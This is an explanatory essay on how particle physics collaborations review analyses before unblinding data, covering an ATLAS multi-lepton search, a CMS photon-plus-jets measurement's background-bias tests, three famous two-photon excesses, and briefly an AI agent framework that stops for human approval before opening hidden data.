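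Another item required the team to answer all comments on the internal note before unblinding. Two Editorial Board members and one convener had sent comments by 10 October, according to another *Weekly update* (Fadol, 2022). Comments can concern any kind of error, from a wrong formula to a missing background. Because of the deadline, the team can't put off an awkward question until it has seen the result.

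### The item that the conveners postponed

In the sixth item, the reviewers asked for "a clear strategy" for signals with a large width. A particle's width is the spread of masses its decays produce, and it is larger for particles that decay faster. The team had simulated A, R and H as narrow, with widths of 10 MeV or less, so nearly all the spread in the measured mass came from the detector. A wide H would make a low, broad hump that is much easier to confuse with background. A limit calculated for a narrow peak would then be too strict, and the team could wrongly exclude a wide particle.

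This item took the longest because it needed new simulations. In mid-January, Fadol reported that the conveners feared the answer might affect the analysis strategy, which is a good reason to want the answer before unblinding.

Fadol (2023), in *Status of the 4ℓ+ Emiss T analysis*, reported on 30 January that the conveners of both the subgroup and the larger physics group had changed their minds and agreed to separate the unblinding approval from the width study. The team would unblind, use the narrow-width result as its main result, and state how the limits weaken for wider particles. To get the results approved later, the team would have to show at least how many wide-signal events its selection kept.

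Practical limits shaped the compromise. The new samples required 4.8 million simulated events for just two mass combinations, and the team wasn't yet sure that ATLAS would grant the request. The conveners suggested reweighting events from the widest sample to derive smaller widths, but the team said it lacked the people to do this. It also wanted results for Moriond, a major winter conference, and said its schedule was very tight.

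The team arguably met the requirement, since the reviewers had asked for a strategy and the January plan was one. But when the team unblinded the data, the conveners' worry that wide signals might call for a different analysis was still unresolved. Not waiting for the answer also saved little time, since Fadol (2023) gave it in a later *Status of the 4ℓ+ Emiss T analysis* on 27 March, five weeks after the first unblinded results. The paper, which came out the following January, reports that the expected limits weaken by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 if the widths of A and H are 15% and 5% of their masses, and by 1.7 to 1.9 if the widths are twice that.

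### The follow-up questions

Reviewers also asked whether the search's subregions overlapped. The fit treats each region as independent evidence, so an event in two regions would count twice. Two independent 2σ excesses of similar weight combine to about 2.8σ, but if the same events produced both, the true excess would still be 2σ.

The categories could have overlapped. Among events with at least one jet, one category requires a missing-momentum significance (missing momentum compared with its likely measurement error) above 3.5 and another requires one above 2.5, so an event at 4 passes both thresholds. Fadol answered that the code sorts events with a chain of "if" and "else if" statements. Each event goes only into the first category whose requirements it meets.

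Reviewers also asked about plots showing the signal peak with the detector's resolution varied up and down within its uncertainty. Both variations made the peak much wider, when one should have made it narrower. The written answer describes a method that widens or narrows the peak by 1.4%, which is too little to explain the plots. The September slides suggest a possible cause. The team took the nominal peak directly from simulation but built the variations from a smooth curve fitted to it, so if the curve fitted badly, both variations would differ from the nominal peak in the same way. Reviewers noticed a related oddity in the uncertainties on the peak's shape, and Fadol replied that the up and down variations shifted by the same amount.

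Reviewers also questioned an improvement in the expected limits, which came after the team had recently added a second way for A to produce four leptons, with two from its own Z boson and two from H. They asked for the ratio of old to new limits and whether a larger share of detected signal events could justify the gain. The ratio ranged from 1.014 to 3.365, depending on the masses. An improvement of more than a factor of three is possible if the added decays are common and easy to detect, but a mistake in the signal's normalisation would produce a similar apparent improvement.

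### What the data contained, and what changed afterwards

Fadol presented the unblinded results on 20 February 2023 in *4ℓ+MET analysis*. The team had found no significant excess, and the published paper reached the same conclusion. The largest excess in the paper is 2.5σ, at an A mass of 510 GeV and an H mass of 380 GeV. Chance alone produces an excess that large in about one of every 160 tests, and the team tested nearly 9,000 mass combinations, many of which share events.

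The event counts are good evidence that the selection stayed fixed after unblinding. Six of the seven signal regions contain the same number of events in the February slides and in the paper, and the seventh went from 665 to 664. The April draft counts jets above 20 GeV and the paper counts them above 30 GeV, but the draft's figure was probably a mistake, because a real change of that size would have moved many events between regions.

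The fit did change, from mass bins of 0.5 GeV in February to bins of 5 GeV in the paper. The paper says the team considered the width of the signal and the stability of the limits. Those are sensible criteria, but the team could see the data when it made the change. The change seems to have done no harm, since the largest excess stayed at 2.5σ and moved by only 5 GeV in each mass.

The observed limits for R ran from 0.027 to 0.532 fb in February and from 6.8 to 119.2 fb in the paper. The February figures count only decays in which H's two Z bosons produce four electrons or muons, about one in 220, and the published figures correct for that fraction. This correction multiplies the observed and expected limits by the same factor, so it can't create or hide an excess. A further *Weekly update* (Fadol Mohammed, 2023) reports that in September 2023 the team was still discussing how to present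 the limits for A.

In its 2022 slides and its April draft, the team translated the limits into exclusions for particular theories with extra Higgs bosons. It also dropped these exclusions from the published paper, and the public documents give no reason.

The fit takes the amount of Z-pair background in each region from the data in that same region, a feature that deserves more attention than it gets in the November list. This is why the expected background in the paper's table of results matches the observed count almost perfectly, for example 197 events against 197. The simulation alone had predicted 243 events in that region. In another region it had predicted 106, and the data contained 135. Because the fit can move the background up or down, the search can detect a peak but not a general surplus of events. This design is reasonable because the team was looking for a narrow peak, and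 it makes the search depend much less on theory. The slides from before unblinding don't include this choice. The internal note may well include it, but without access to the note, an outsider can't tell whether the team made the choice before or after it saw that the predictions were off.

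## A CMS photon measurement: how much bias in the background model is acceptable

The ATLAS reviewers had a list of items to check, but the public record of one CMS review mostly concerns a single problem. The simulated background didn't match the data in one jet variable, and the reviewers had to decide whether the mismatch was small enough for the team to unblind.

The record is mainly slides on the public website of DESY, a German particle physics laboratory. One set quotes a message from the conveners and gives the analysis number, SMP-19-005. Another contains a request from Claude Charlot, the chair of the Analysis Review Committee (ARC). The two sets almost certainly describe the same analysis, because the team's slides list Charlot among the four members of the ARC for SMP-19-005 and both sets concern the same jet variable.

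### A small signal on a large background

When two protons collide, a quark in each can emit a W boson, and the two W bosons can fuse into a photon. The quarks continue at a small angle to the beam and produce two jets that are far apart. The CMS Collaboration (2025) reported the first observation of this process in *Measurements of electroweak production of a photon in association with two jets*. CMS measured a rate of 202 fb, with an uncertainty of about 34 fb, compared with a prediction of 177 fb. It had released the same measured rate that May as a preliminary result, in *Observation and differential measurement of electroweak production of one photon* (2025).

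The strong force also produces a photon and two jets, about 30 times as often. Physicists call this the QCD background, after the theory of the strong force. After all cuts, CMS expected 257,776 events, including 9,824 signal events, and recorded 248,390. The data fell short by almost as many events as the entire expected signal. The QCD prediction is so uncertain that this shortfall was only about one standard deviation, so nobody could find the signal by counting events.

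The team instead trained a boosted decision tree (BDT), a machine-learning classifier that scores each event between 0 and 1. Signal events tend to score high. The fit lets the total QCD background vary freely and finds the signal from the shape of the score distribution, so an error in the background's shape can bias the result much more than an error in its total. Even among events that score above 0.9, only about 24% are signal. If the simulation predicted 5% too little background there and nothing else in the fit compensated, the measured signal would be about 16% too large, which is roughly the uncertainty on the published result.

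### What the reviewers wanted before unblinding

The conveners invited the ARC to start its review after the team had answered the main comments from its pre-approval. Because the analysis was still blinded, they left its status in the CMS database at "GoingToPreApp". They asked the ARC to look first for "any showstoppers for the unblinding" and said they would change the status only after that check.

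In this analysis, the pre-approval talk came first, then the ARC's examination of the case for unblinding, then the formal pre-approval. Other CMS teams seem to follow a different order. CMS's *Main Features of Combine*, a tutorial on the collaboration's statistical software, advises teams to have their main results ready by the pre-approval talk, so they would have to unblind before it.

The conveners also left open whether the fit should include the control region the team had proposed, because the simulation might not describe Δη well enough. Δη is the separation between the two jets in pseudorapidity, which is zero for a jet at right angles to the beam and grows as the jet gets closer to the beam. A large Δη is one of the main signs of the signal. The BDT uses both Δη and each jet's pseudorapidity as inputs, so an error in the simulated Δη directly affects its score.

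Charlot asked the team to reweight the simulation so that the Δη distribution had the same shape as in data, and to recalculate the expected result "before unblinding". In reweighting, if the data contain 10% more events than the simulation at some value of Δη, each simulated event at that value counts as 1.1 events.

The team derived these factors from events in which the combined mass of the two jets was between 400 and 500 GeV, a range just below the search's cut at 500 GeV that contains almost no signal. Using the signal region would have broken the blinding. It would also have forced the background to match data that include the signal, so part of the signal would have been counted as background. As a check, the team derived the factors again after subtracting the expected signal from the data, and the two versions agreed within their uncertainties. The method assumes that the simulation's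 error is the same above 500 GeV as below it.

### Measuring the bias with toy datasets

Reweighting gives a second background model. The team used a test from the CMS tutorial *Parametric Models in Combine* to find out how much the choice between models matters.

The tutorial's example is the decay of the Higgs boson to two photons. The background falls smoothly as the two-photon mass increases, but nobody knows exactly which function it follows. An exponential, a power law and a polynomial can all look reasonable. Wardle points out in *The discrete profiling method* that the choice can still change the measured signal.

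An analyst starts by treating one function, say the exponential, as the truth. The analyst draws 1,000 toy datasets from it, each with a signal of known strength added, and then fits every toy with a different function, say the polynomial. For each toy, the pull is

pull = (true signal strength − fitted signal strength) / uncertainty from the fit.

The pull here is a different quantity from the pulls in the ATLAS plots, which described nuisance parameters. Suppose the true strength is 1 and the fit to one toy gives 0.94 ± 0.12. The pull is 0.5. A single pull of 0.5 isn't evidence of bias, because toys scatter, but over 1,000 toys the pulls from an unbiased fit will have an average of about zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The bias is the average pull. If it is 0.2, the fit typically finds too little signal, by a fifth of its own uncertainty.

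The number of toys matters too. With 1,000 toys, chance moves the average by about 0.03. With 100, chance would move it by about 0.1, and a bias of 0.2 would be hard to tell from no bias.

The photon measurement has no background function, because its fit uses histograms of simulated BDT scores. The natural equivalent is to draw toys from the reweighted histogram and fit them with the original one, or the other way round, and the team presumably did this. In its slides, the team set the acceptable bias at 0.2 and gave the total uncertainty at the time as 12%. It concluded that the bias had a negligible effect and the background model was acceptable, provided that all the mismodelling came from the background.

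### Is 0.2 a good threshold?

The team justified the limit of 0.2 by calculating that a bias of that size, counted as an extra, independent uncertainty, would multiply the total uncertainty by √(1 + 0.2²), an increase of just under 2%. Some CMS analyses use a stricter limit of 0.14, which keeps the increase below 1%. CMS advises analysts to choose the limit before they run the test, since an analyst who has already found a bias of 0.17 has an obvious reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.14.

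But a team that passes the test usually tolerates the bias without widening its error bar, so it makes more sense to ask how often the error bar still contains the true value. Without bias, an interval of ±1σ does so 68.3% of the time. With a bias of bσ, the figure is Φ(1 − b) − Φ(−1 − b), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

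| Bias, in units of σ | Growth in uncertainty if the team added it | How often ±1σ contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68.3% |
| 0.14 | 1.0% | 67.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 47.7% |

By this measure, 0.2 is a sensible limit. A bias of that size lowers coverage by one percentage point, whereas a bias of 1σ lowers it by more than 20, so the error bar misses the true value more than half the time.

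A discovery claim is more sensitive to bias. Suppose there is no signal, and the background model pushes the fitted signal up by 0.2σ. An apparent 5σ excess then needs a fluctuation of only 4.8σ, which raises its probability from about one in 3.5 million to one in 1.3 million. The p-value is still tiny, but it is wrong by almost a factor of three. The tutorial suggests repeating the toys with no signal, which would show whether the bias is as large in that case.

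Averaging measurements also doesn't remove a bias they share. Ten equally precise measurements might use the same faulty simulation and share a bias of 0.2σ, small enough for each team to pass its own test, with errors that are otherwise independent. Averaging them reduces the uncertainty by a factor of √10 but leaves the bias unchanged. The bias is then 0.63 times the uncertainty on the average, and the average's error bar contains the true value only 59% of the time.

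Because the limit is relative to the total uncertainty, an imprecise measurement is allowed a larger bias than a precise one. In the published photon result, 0.2σ is about 7 fb, which equals the statistical uncertainty from the data. A bias of that size looks small only because other uncertainties are much larger, such as the 22 fb from the jet energies.

### The models that nobody tested

The toys only compare models that somebody has thought of. *Parametric Models in Combine*, the slides by Cormier, Nigamova and Wardle that go with the tutorial, defines the bias of one background model by assuming that a different one is true. A small bias therefore shows that the models agree about the signal, but it is weak evidence about the real background unless that background lies within the range the models cover.

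In the photon measurement, that range was narrow, because one model was the simulation and the other was the same simulation with one variable corrected. If the simulation also got something else wrong, or if the error in Δη grew at higher jet masses, both models would share the mistake and the toys would not reveal it.

The published paper contains a hint that something else was wrong. The measured distribution of the second jet's pseudorapidity differs from the prediction by about two standard deviations. The CMS Collaboration suggests that the QCD simulation may be responsible, because it leaves the second jet out of the main calculation and adds it in a later, more approximate step. Δη depends directly on the second jet's direction, so this could well be the problem that had worried the reviewers, or a closely related one.

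The agreement between the measured rate and theory doesn't rule out a bias either. The two differ by 25 fb, which is within the uncertainty, and would still agree if the true answer were 10 fb higher or lower. The paper describes neither the reweighting nor the toy test. Its fit includes no control region for the QCD background, so the team apparently answered the conveners' question by leaving that region out.

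Wardle lists several other ways to handle an unknown background, from picking a favourite function and ignoring the rest to adding the difference between functions as an uncertainty. In its 2012 Higgs discovery paper, CMS used a more flexible function, which reduces the bias but increases the statistical uncertainty. Discrete profiling treats the choice of function as another nuisance parameter. The fit tries every function at each possible signal strength and keeps the best one, with a penalty for functions that have more parameters. If the functions give different signal strengths, the error bar can widen. This is better than relying on one function, but someone still has to choose which functions to include.

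### What turned up after unblinding

Before unblinding, the team expected to measure a signal strength of 1 with an uncertainty of about 0.15. *VBF gamma + jets (Unblinded)*, by An, Becerril Gonzalez and colleagues, later reported good agreement between the real score distribution and the simulation above a score of 0.6, where most of the signal is.

The team also wanted to measure how the signal varies with six other quantities. When it unblinded those distributions, the data and the simulation disagreed in some of them. The disagreement seems to have been worst at small values of Δφ, the angle between the two jets around the beam. The team repeated the main fit without the small-angle events to see whether they had distorted it. The signal strength was 1.16 both times, with an uncertainty of about 0.11, and largely the same nuisance parameters had the most effect on it.

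That is decent evidence that the main result didn't depend on the problem. But Δφ was one of the six quantities in the team's slides, and the paper replaces it, without giving a reason, with a variable that describes the photon's position relative to the jets. Dropping a distribution that the simulation can't describe may be sensible, but the team did it after seeing the disagreement, and readers of the paper have no way to know that. The test before unblinding couldn't have prevented this, because it concerned a different variable and only the overall rate.

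### Checks that CMS has turned into software

Someone has to choose the models and the threshold for the toy test, but CMS has automated some simpler checks in and around Combine, its statistical software. An analyst describes the statistical model to Combine in a text file called a datacard. *The CMS statistical analysis and combination tool* explains that the datacard lists each process, the number of events expected from it, and the effect of every uncertainty. Large analyses have thousands of these entries, and it is easy to get one wrong.

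CMS's *Validating datacards* documents a program that looks for suspicious entries. An uncertainty that changes the shape of a distribution comes with two extra histograms, one for an upward shift of the nuisance parameter and one for a downward shift. The program issues a warning if the two are identical, if either is empty when the original isn't, or if both change the number of events in the same direction. It also warns about:

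- uncertainties that change a process's expected count by more than 10%;
- supposed shape uncertainties that hardly change the shape;
- processes with no events;
- bins with signal but no background.

A signal process that contributes less than 0.1% of the signal in its category gets a milder alert, since it is harmless but may slow down the fit.

Some of these almost always indicate a mistake. For example, an analyst who loads the same file twice will get identical up and down histograms, and a reviewer is unlikely to spot that on a plot with a hundred uncertainties. CMS also tells analysts to correct any bin that has signal but no background.

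Other warnings can be false alarms. Suppose an analysis requires exactly one jet above some energy. Shifting the jet energies up gives some events a second jet, and shifting them down leaves some events with none, so both shifts reduce the number of events that pass. The 10% limit also needs interpretation. CMS considers a larger uncertainty plausible if it covers a known flaw in an analysis's own method, but probably not if it describes the theoretical rate of top-quark pairs. CMS calls the limit for a genuine shape effect "somewhat arbitrary".

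There can also be too many warnings to investigate one at a time. The example output in the documentation has 25,900 for a single model, so the analyst has to decide which kinds to take seriously.

The program also misses errors that a reviewer might catch. It would not flag the two ATLAS resolution variations that both widened the signal peak, as long as the histograms differed slightly and contained about the right number of events. It also can't detect that the analyst forgot to include an uncertainty. It never compares the model with data, so the photon measurement's background could have passed every check even though it modelled Δη wrongly.

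CMS also has a check that works while the data are hidden. According to *Main Features of Combine*, every analysis in its Higgs group must fit Asimov datasets, one with a signal and one without. The fit should return exactly the signal the analyst put in and give believable uncertainties for the nuisance parameters. Like the signal injection tests in the ATLAS search, this check can't show whether the model is right.

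A goodness-of-fit test does compare the model with data. Combine offers several, and the tutorial uses one called "saturated", which measures how much worse the model fits than an imaginary model free to match every bin exactly. For a bin with n events where the model expects ν, the mismatch is

2 × [ν − n + n ln(n/ν)].

A bin with 120 events where the model expects 100 contributes about 3.8 to the goodness-of-fit statistic, close to the 4 expected for a 2σ deviation. The program adds up the contributions from all the bins, plus a penalty for any nuisance parameters that the fit has moved, and repeats the calculation for 1,000 toy datasets drawn from the model. If only ten toys fit worse than the real data, the model is probably wrong somewhere. The test works only on binned data.

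Passing the goodness-of-fit test is weaker evidence than failing it. In a histogram with 100 bins, the total mismatch is typically about 100, give or take 14. A 3σ deviation in one bin adds about 9, which is too little to stand out from that scatter, even if the bin is where the signal should be. A flexible model can also fit well for the wrong reason, because a shift in a nuisance parameter can compensate for a mistake. So a model can pass and still give a biased signal, or fail because of a bin that has no effect on the signal. The toy test is a better guide to how much a known flaw matters, but the goodness-of-fit test can detect flaws that nobody suspected.

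The goodness-of-fit test needs real data, so before unblinding a team can run it only outside the hidden region. CMS says most analyses run their fit checks blind and then repeat them on the real data. It requires teams to keep their datacards in a shared repository and offers automatic tests that can run after every change. The conveners still usually ask to see the results before they let the analysis move on.

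Combine can also use hidden data without the analyst intending it. According to CMS's *Common Statistical Methods*, when someone asks for an expected limit, the program by default first fits the observed data and adjusts the nuisance parameters to match. The expected limit then depends on the data in the signal region, though indirectly, mostly through quantities such as the background rate. An option called "blind" turns this off. CMS's instructions conflict about a second option, which replaces the data with an Asimov dataset. The manual warns analysts never to use it for blind limits, while the newer tutorial recommends it as a general way of blinding that works with every method. A reviewer can't tell from an expected limit which option the team used.

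## Three two-photon signals and what approval did for each

A new particle that decays to two photons should produce a narrow peak in the distribution of two-photon masses, above a smooth background. Between 2011 and 2015, physicists at the LHC reported three such peaks that attracted wide attention. Four ATLAS members claimed one near 115 GeV in 2011, before any reviewer had examined their work. ATLAS and CMS announced the Higgs boson near 125 GeV in 2012, and in 2015 both reported an excess near 750 GeV. The Higgs boson was real, but the other two peaks disappeared when more data came in, even though the 750 GeV excess had gone through the collaborations' normal review.

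### The unreviewed claim at 115 GeV

On 21 April 2011, four physicists from the University of Wisconsin–Madison circulated an internal ATLAS note. Somebody posted its abstract anonymously on the blog of the mathematician Peter Woit, who reprinted it in *This Week's Rumor*. The physicists had found a two-photon peak near 115 GeV with a significance of 4σ. The peak was about thirty times larger than a Higgs boson should produce, so they called it "the first definitive observation of physics beyond the standard model".

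They had reasons to look at 115 GeV. The abstract cites possible Higgs events at about that mass from LEP, an earlier CERN collider, and an internal ATLAS note from November 2010. ATLAS had also shown its 2010 data at a winter conference, with a small upward fluctuation at 115 GeV that was compatible with background, according to Science 2.0's *Excess what excess ATLAS clarifies*. Those 2010 data made up 59% of the sample behind the 4σ claim. Much of the evidence for the peak therefore came from data already known to fluctuate upward there, which made it weaker than 4σ would normally imply.

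Commenters on Woit's blog who said they belonged to ATLAS explained that any member could write a note of this type without going through the usual working group and review board. A physicist from a rival experiment, who had found a copy of the note on an office printer, thought its background estimate was crude.

A CERN spokesman said the observation "is probably nothing" (Jordans, *CERN physics lab downplays claim of key discovery*, Associated Press, 2011). ATLAS published its own analysis, *Update of Background Studies in the Search for the Higgs Boson* (2011), on 8 May, 17 days after the date on the internal note. The analysis doesn't mention the leak. ATLAS raised the energy threshold for recording events but otherwise kept its earlier event selection, which it applied to a larger sample from 2011. It expected 301 ± 72 events between 100 and 150 GeV and found 291.

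With an uncertainty that large, the total is weak evidence for or against a narrow peak. The mass distribution is better. A new particle would have put most of its events in two neighbouring bins, and ATLAS saw no such excess with its standard selection or with the others it tried. Significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so a real 4σ signal should have reached about 5.7σ in the 2010 and 2011 data that ATLAS now had. ATLAS later doubled the 2011 sample and still found no significant excess, as it reported in *Search for the Higgs Boson in the Diphoton Channel*.

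The public record doesn't make clear whether the peak came from chance, a poor background estimate or a selection that happened to favour it. A review board would probably have asked about all three. ATLAS had nothing to retract because the claim had never passed review, but the review procedure couldn't stop one of its roughly 3,000 members from making the claim public.

### The Higgs boson in 2012

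By the end of 2011, searches had narrowed the most likely mass of the Higgs boson to between 114.4 and 127 GeV, and both ATLAS and CMS had seen excesses of 2 to 3σ near 125 GeV. CMS decided to hide that whole range in the data it would take in 2012.

CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012) describes the plan CMS made before it started taking the new data. Teams studying five kinds of Higgs decay would improve their analyses using only the expected sensitivity. The collaboration would assess and pre-approve the analyses using roughly the first half of the data, then look at the hidden range on 15 June. After that, the teams could add new data but not redesign their analyses.

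On the day, the ARCs declared all five analyses ready, and hundreds of CMS members watched the results in person or by video. The public record is unusually clear here about who allowed a CMS unblinding. But the fixed date put pressure on the reviewers, and because every analysis was ready in time, nobody outside CMS can tell whether a committee would have held back one that wasn't.

CMS also protected the result by having at least two groups perform each of the five analyses independently, and the team that combined the results validated its method before the unblinding. In its public statement on the discovery, CMS (2012) reported using data taken up to 18 June, so a substantial part of the 2012 sample entered the analysis after physicists had seen the first results. CMS had planned to include all data available up to a scheduled pause in LHC running, so it could not choose to stop when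 the peak looked best.

On 4 July, CMS announced a 5σ excess. CERN Courier reports 5.0σ for all five decays combined at a mass of 125.5 GeV, where CMS had expected 5.8σ. The measured signal strength was 0.87 ± 0.23. Tuning the analysis towards a discovery would tend to push that number up, so a value slightly below 1 is mildly reassuring.

At the same seminar, ATLAS announced a 5σ excess near 126 GeV. *Observation of an excess of events* reports its two-photon search, which also combined data from 2011 and 2012. There seems to be no public account as detailed as CERN Courier's that covers when ATLAS fixed its blinding procedure, which analyses it blinded or who let the teams unblind them.

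The 2012 blinding had an obvious limitation, which is that everyone already knew where to look. CMS couldn't hide the 2011 data again, and those data contributed to the 5σ. A rough calculation shows how much the new data added. Suppose the 2011 data gave an excess of 3σ and the two years carried equal weight. The combined significance is then the sum of the two divided by √2, so the 2012 data had to contribute

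5 × √2 − 3 ≈ 4.1σ.

Chance would produce an excess that large at a given mass about once in 40,000 tries. The earlier hint had indicated the mass, so CMS didn't have to discount the new evidence much for having searched in many places. Knowing the mass in advance made the 2012 data a better test, provided that nobody adjusted the analysis to fit the new events, which the blinding was meant to prevent.

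CMS was less effective at keeping its results secret than at blinding its analysis. The physicist Sean Carroll, who posted a video of the internal talks in *Unblinding the Higgs* (2013), traced the rumours of June 2012 to the meetings where those talks were given. By the time CMS published its explanation of blinding on 28 June, its members had known the first results for almost two weeks.

### The excess near 750 GeV

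In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS presented searches for heavier particles that decay to two photons, using the first data from collisions at a higher energy. Both saw more events than expected at around the same mass.

CMS described its blinding in *Search for new physics in high mass diphoton events in proton-proton collisions* (2015). It chose its cuts using simulated events and fixed them before looking at the mass distribution above 500 GeV. It looked at other properties of the events in that region, including the total number, to check that the simulation was adequate. These checks led to no change in the cuts. CMS selected 260 photon pairs above 500 GeV. That total varies by about 16 through chance, so it could hardly have revealed a peak of a few events.

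ATLAS's public note, *Search for resonances decaying to photon pairs* (2015), doesn't mention blinding. But in slides with the same title, Berger, Delmastro and colleagues (2015) reported that the selection was "frozen before unblinding the data" and that the team had checked its background model on partially unblinded data, sorted into large mass bins.

Large bins hide a narrow peak better than a broad one, and the ATLAS excess turned out to be broad. The slides don't give the bin size. In the final paper, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), ATLAS counted 29 events between 600 and 700 GeV and 31 between 700 and 840 GeV. The background falls steeply with mass, so someone who saw bins of that size might have suspected an excess.

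There is little sign that this affected the result. ATLAS used the simplest background function whose bias stayed below 20% of the statistical uncertainty, a limit similar to the one in the CMS photon measurement. That function predicted 6.8 background events between 720 and 780 GeV, and a separate method based mostly on theoretical calculations predicted 6.7.

Neither collaboration's public note names the people who approved the unblinding.

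The results were reported with both a local and a global significance. The local significance describes how unlikely the excess would be if the team had tested only that mass and width. The global significance accounts for the team having searched a whole range and being ready to report a peak anywhere in it. To calculate the global significance for its final paper, ATLAS generated many artificial datasets with no signal and found the most significant peak in each, at any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and any width up to 10% of the mass. It then counted how often that peak was at least as significant as the one in the real data.

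CMS updated its result in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016) after adding data taken with the detector's magnet off and older data from lower-energy collisions. The table gives the main results from both collaborations, and its last column is calculated from the global significance.

| Search | Local significance | Global significance | Chance of a peak this significant anywhere |
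|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, December 2015, narrow particle | 3.6σ | 2.0σ | 1 in 44 |
| ATLAS, December 2015, wide particle | 3.9σ | 2.3σ | 1 in 93 |
| CMS, December 2015, narrow particle | 2.6σ | below 1.2σ | more than 1 in 9 |
| ATLAS, June 2016, wide particle | 3.9σ | 2.1σ | 1 in 56 |
| CMS, June 2016, narrow particle | 3.4σ | 1.6σ | 1 in 18 |

At a single mass and width, the probability that chance alone would produce an excess of at least 3.9σ is about one in 21,000. Because the search covered many masses and widths, a fluke that significant was about 370 times more likely to appear somewhere in it.

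ATLAS made one important choice after it saw the data. It first fitted the data assuming a narrow particle, but the peak was broader than a narrow particle should look in the detector, so the fit shifted the nuisance parameter for the photon energy resolution by about 1.5σ. ATLAS then tried wide particles, which raised the local significance from 3.6σ to 3.9σ. Readers could judge the extra 0.3σ for themselves, because ATLAS said in its note that it tried wide particles after seeing the narrow fit, and its global significance for the wide fit accounts for the search over widths.

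The team also checked the events near the peak for errors. Berger and colleagues mention about 500 plots in the supporting documents for these checks, none of which showed a detector problem or an unusual background. Delmastro (2016), the analysis contact, told other physicists in January 2016 that the global significance was "really small" and that there was no reason to get too excited.

Many theorists got excited anyway, and by the following August they had produced about 500 studies of the excess, according to Cernipedia's *750 GeV diphoton excess*. They had more reason for interest than either global significance suggests, because two experiments had seen a peak in nearly the same place. Once ATLAS had picked out the mass, the local significance was the more relevant figure for CMS. Combining ATLAS's global 2.0σ with CMS's local 2.6σ, with equal weights, gives about 3.3σ for a narrow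 particle. For a wide one, CMS had only 1.9σ, and the combination is about 3.0σ. The chance of such a coincidence was roughly one in 700 to one in 1,700.

In 2016, ATLAS collected almost four times as much data as in 2015. *Search for new physics through γγ channel in ATLAS* (Yap, 2016) reports that ATLAS also reprocessed the 2015 data with improved software, which reduced the excess from 3.9σ to 3.4σ and moved it from 750 to 730 GeV. A real signal of that size should have reached about 6.6σ in the 2016 data alone, but *Search for scalar diphoton resonances with 15.4 fb−1 of data* (2016) reports no significant excess in that data. If the 2015 peak had been a particle, the two years of data would have disagreed at the 2.7σ level. ATLAS concluded that the peak had probably been an upward fluctuation, according to Physics World's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*, and CMS found no significant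 excess either.

The drop from 3.9σ to 3.4σ illustrates what blinding protects against. At a fixed mass and width, a 3.4σ fluke is about seven times as likely as a 3.9σ one. Most of the difference seems to have come from applying better software to the same collisions. Both versions of the software were defensible, and a team that could see the peak while choosing between them would have had a reason to prefer the older one.

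### Chance and analysts' choices

Review before unblinding protects a result from mistakes and from choices that favour a particular answer, but not from chance. If the data happen to contain a few extra events at 750 GeV, even a perfectly designed and blinded analysis will find them.

Such excesses are bound to occur when physicists run enough tests. The probability of an upward fluctuation of at least 3σ is 0.00135, so 1,000 independent tests with no signal will produce about 1.35 of them on average, with a 74% chance of at least one. At 5σ, the chance of getting any in 1,000 tests falls to about 1 in 3,500, which is a good reason to demand 5σ for a discovery.

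The only other ways to guard against chance fluctuations are to count how many places the team searched and to take more data, and both work better if the analysis was blind. ATLAS could calculate a global significance because it knew which masses and widths it had tested. The calculation would not have accounted for any other cuts that analysts had tried while looking at the peak, like the ten versions of a selection in the earlier example. Nobody outside the group that made the 2011 claim knew how many selections it had tried, and the abstract gives no global significance.

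The 2011 note and the 2015 ATLAS analysis reported peaks of almost the same local significance, 4σ and 3.9σ. The Wisconsin group announced new physics. ATLAS reported a global significance of about 2σ, and CMS described its own result as a "modest excess" that needed more data. The reviewed peak was also a fluke, but what the collaborations wrote about it remained correct after the peak had gone.

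Reviewers also can't tell which excesses are real. Tommaso Dorigo, a CMS member, told Physics World that the 750 GeV data had looked similar to the early two-photon signs of the Higgs boson in 2011. The Higgs excess grew with more data, while the 750 GeV excess vanished. A reviewer in December 2011 or December 2015 could have checked the cuts, the background and the fit without knowing whether the excess would grow or vanish.

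### How much can three famous cases show?

These cases are a poor sample of the work ATLAS and CMS review, because they became famous for their striking peaks. If reviewers find a serious error in a search and the corrected analysis then sees nothing, hardly anyone outside the collaboration hears about it. The cases also differ in more than how they were reviewed. In 2012 there was a particle to find, and a careless, unblinded analysis would probably have found it too, given enough data, so the discovery is weak evidence that approval works.

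The 750 GeV excess is enough to show that approval doesn't guarantee a real signal. But famous cases can't show how many false signals approval prevents, because those signals never become famous.

The collaborations could learn much more from their own records. For every request to unblind, they could publish what the reviewers asked for, which errors they found, how much the expected result changed, and whether they refused or delayed permission. They could also count the known errors that review missed, which teams discovered only after unblinding. They could test review more directly by planting mistakes in some analysis notes and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

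Another way to look for tuning is to count excesses. With no new particles and no tuning, about 2.3% of independent tests should show an excess of 2σ or more. If tuning raised that to 5%, about 250 independent tests would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. ATLAS and CMS have published enough searches to try this, though neighbouring masses in one search share events and so don't count as separate tests.

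That would show whether reviewed results are biased, but if they aren't, it wouldn't show whether review is the reason. That would require comparing reviewed searches with unreviewed ones, using about 600 independent tests in each group, and the collaborations publish almost no unreviewed searches. Physicists outside CMS analyse its public data without going through its internal review, and they may be the closest comparison group. But they know the detector less well, so a higher error rate among them wouldn't necessarily be due to the missing review.

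## An AI agent framework that stops for human approval

Just Furnish Context (JFC) is a framework in which AI agents carry out a particle physics analysis, from the first plan to the written report. The agents must stop for a person's approval before they open all the hidden data. Four physicists at MIT and one at CERN built it. They copied the stages of a collaboration's review and assigned most of the reviewing to other agents.

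*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of JFC on public data from CMS and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two older CERN experiments that studied electron-positron collisions. Each run started from a written prompt that named the quantity to measure and the location of the data. The agents then chose the cuts, the background estimates, the uncertainties and the fit. A run took roughly ten hours on a subscription that costs about $200 a month.

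The team presents the results as a demonstration and wants physicists to check each one independently before anyone relies on it. Most of the runs repeated measurements whose answers were already known. One run mapped how quarks radiate inside jets, which, as far as the team knows, had not been done before for electron–positron collisions.

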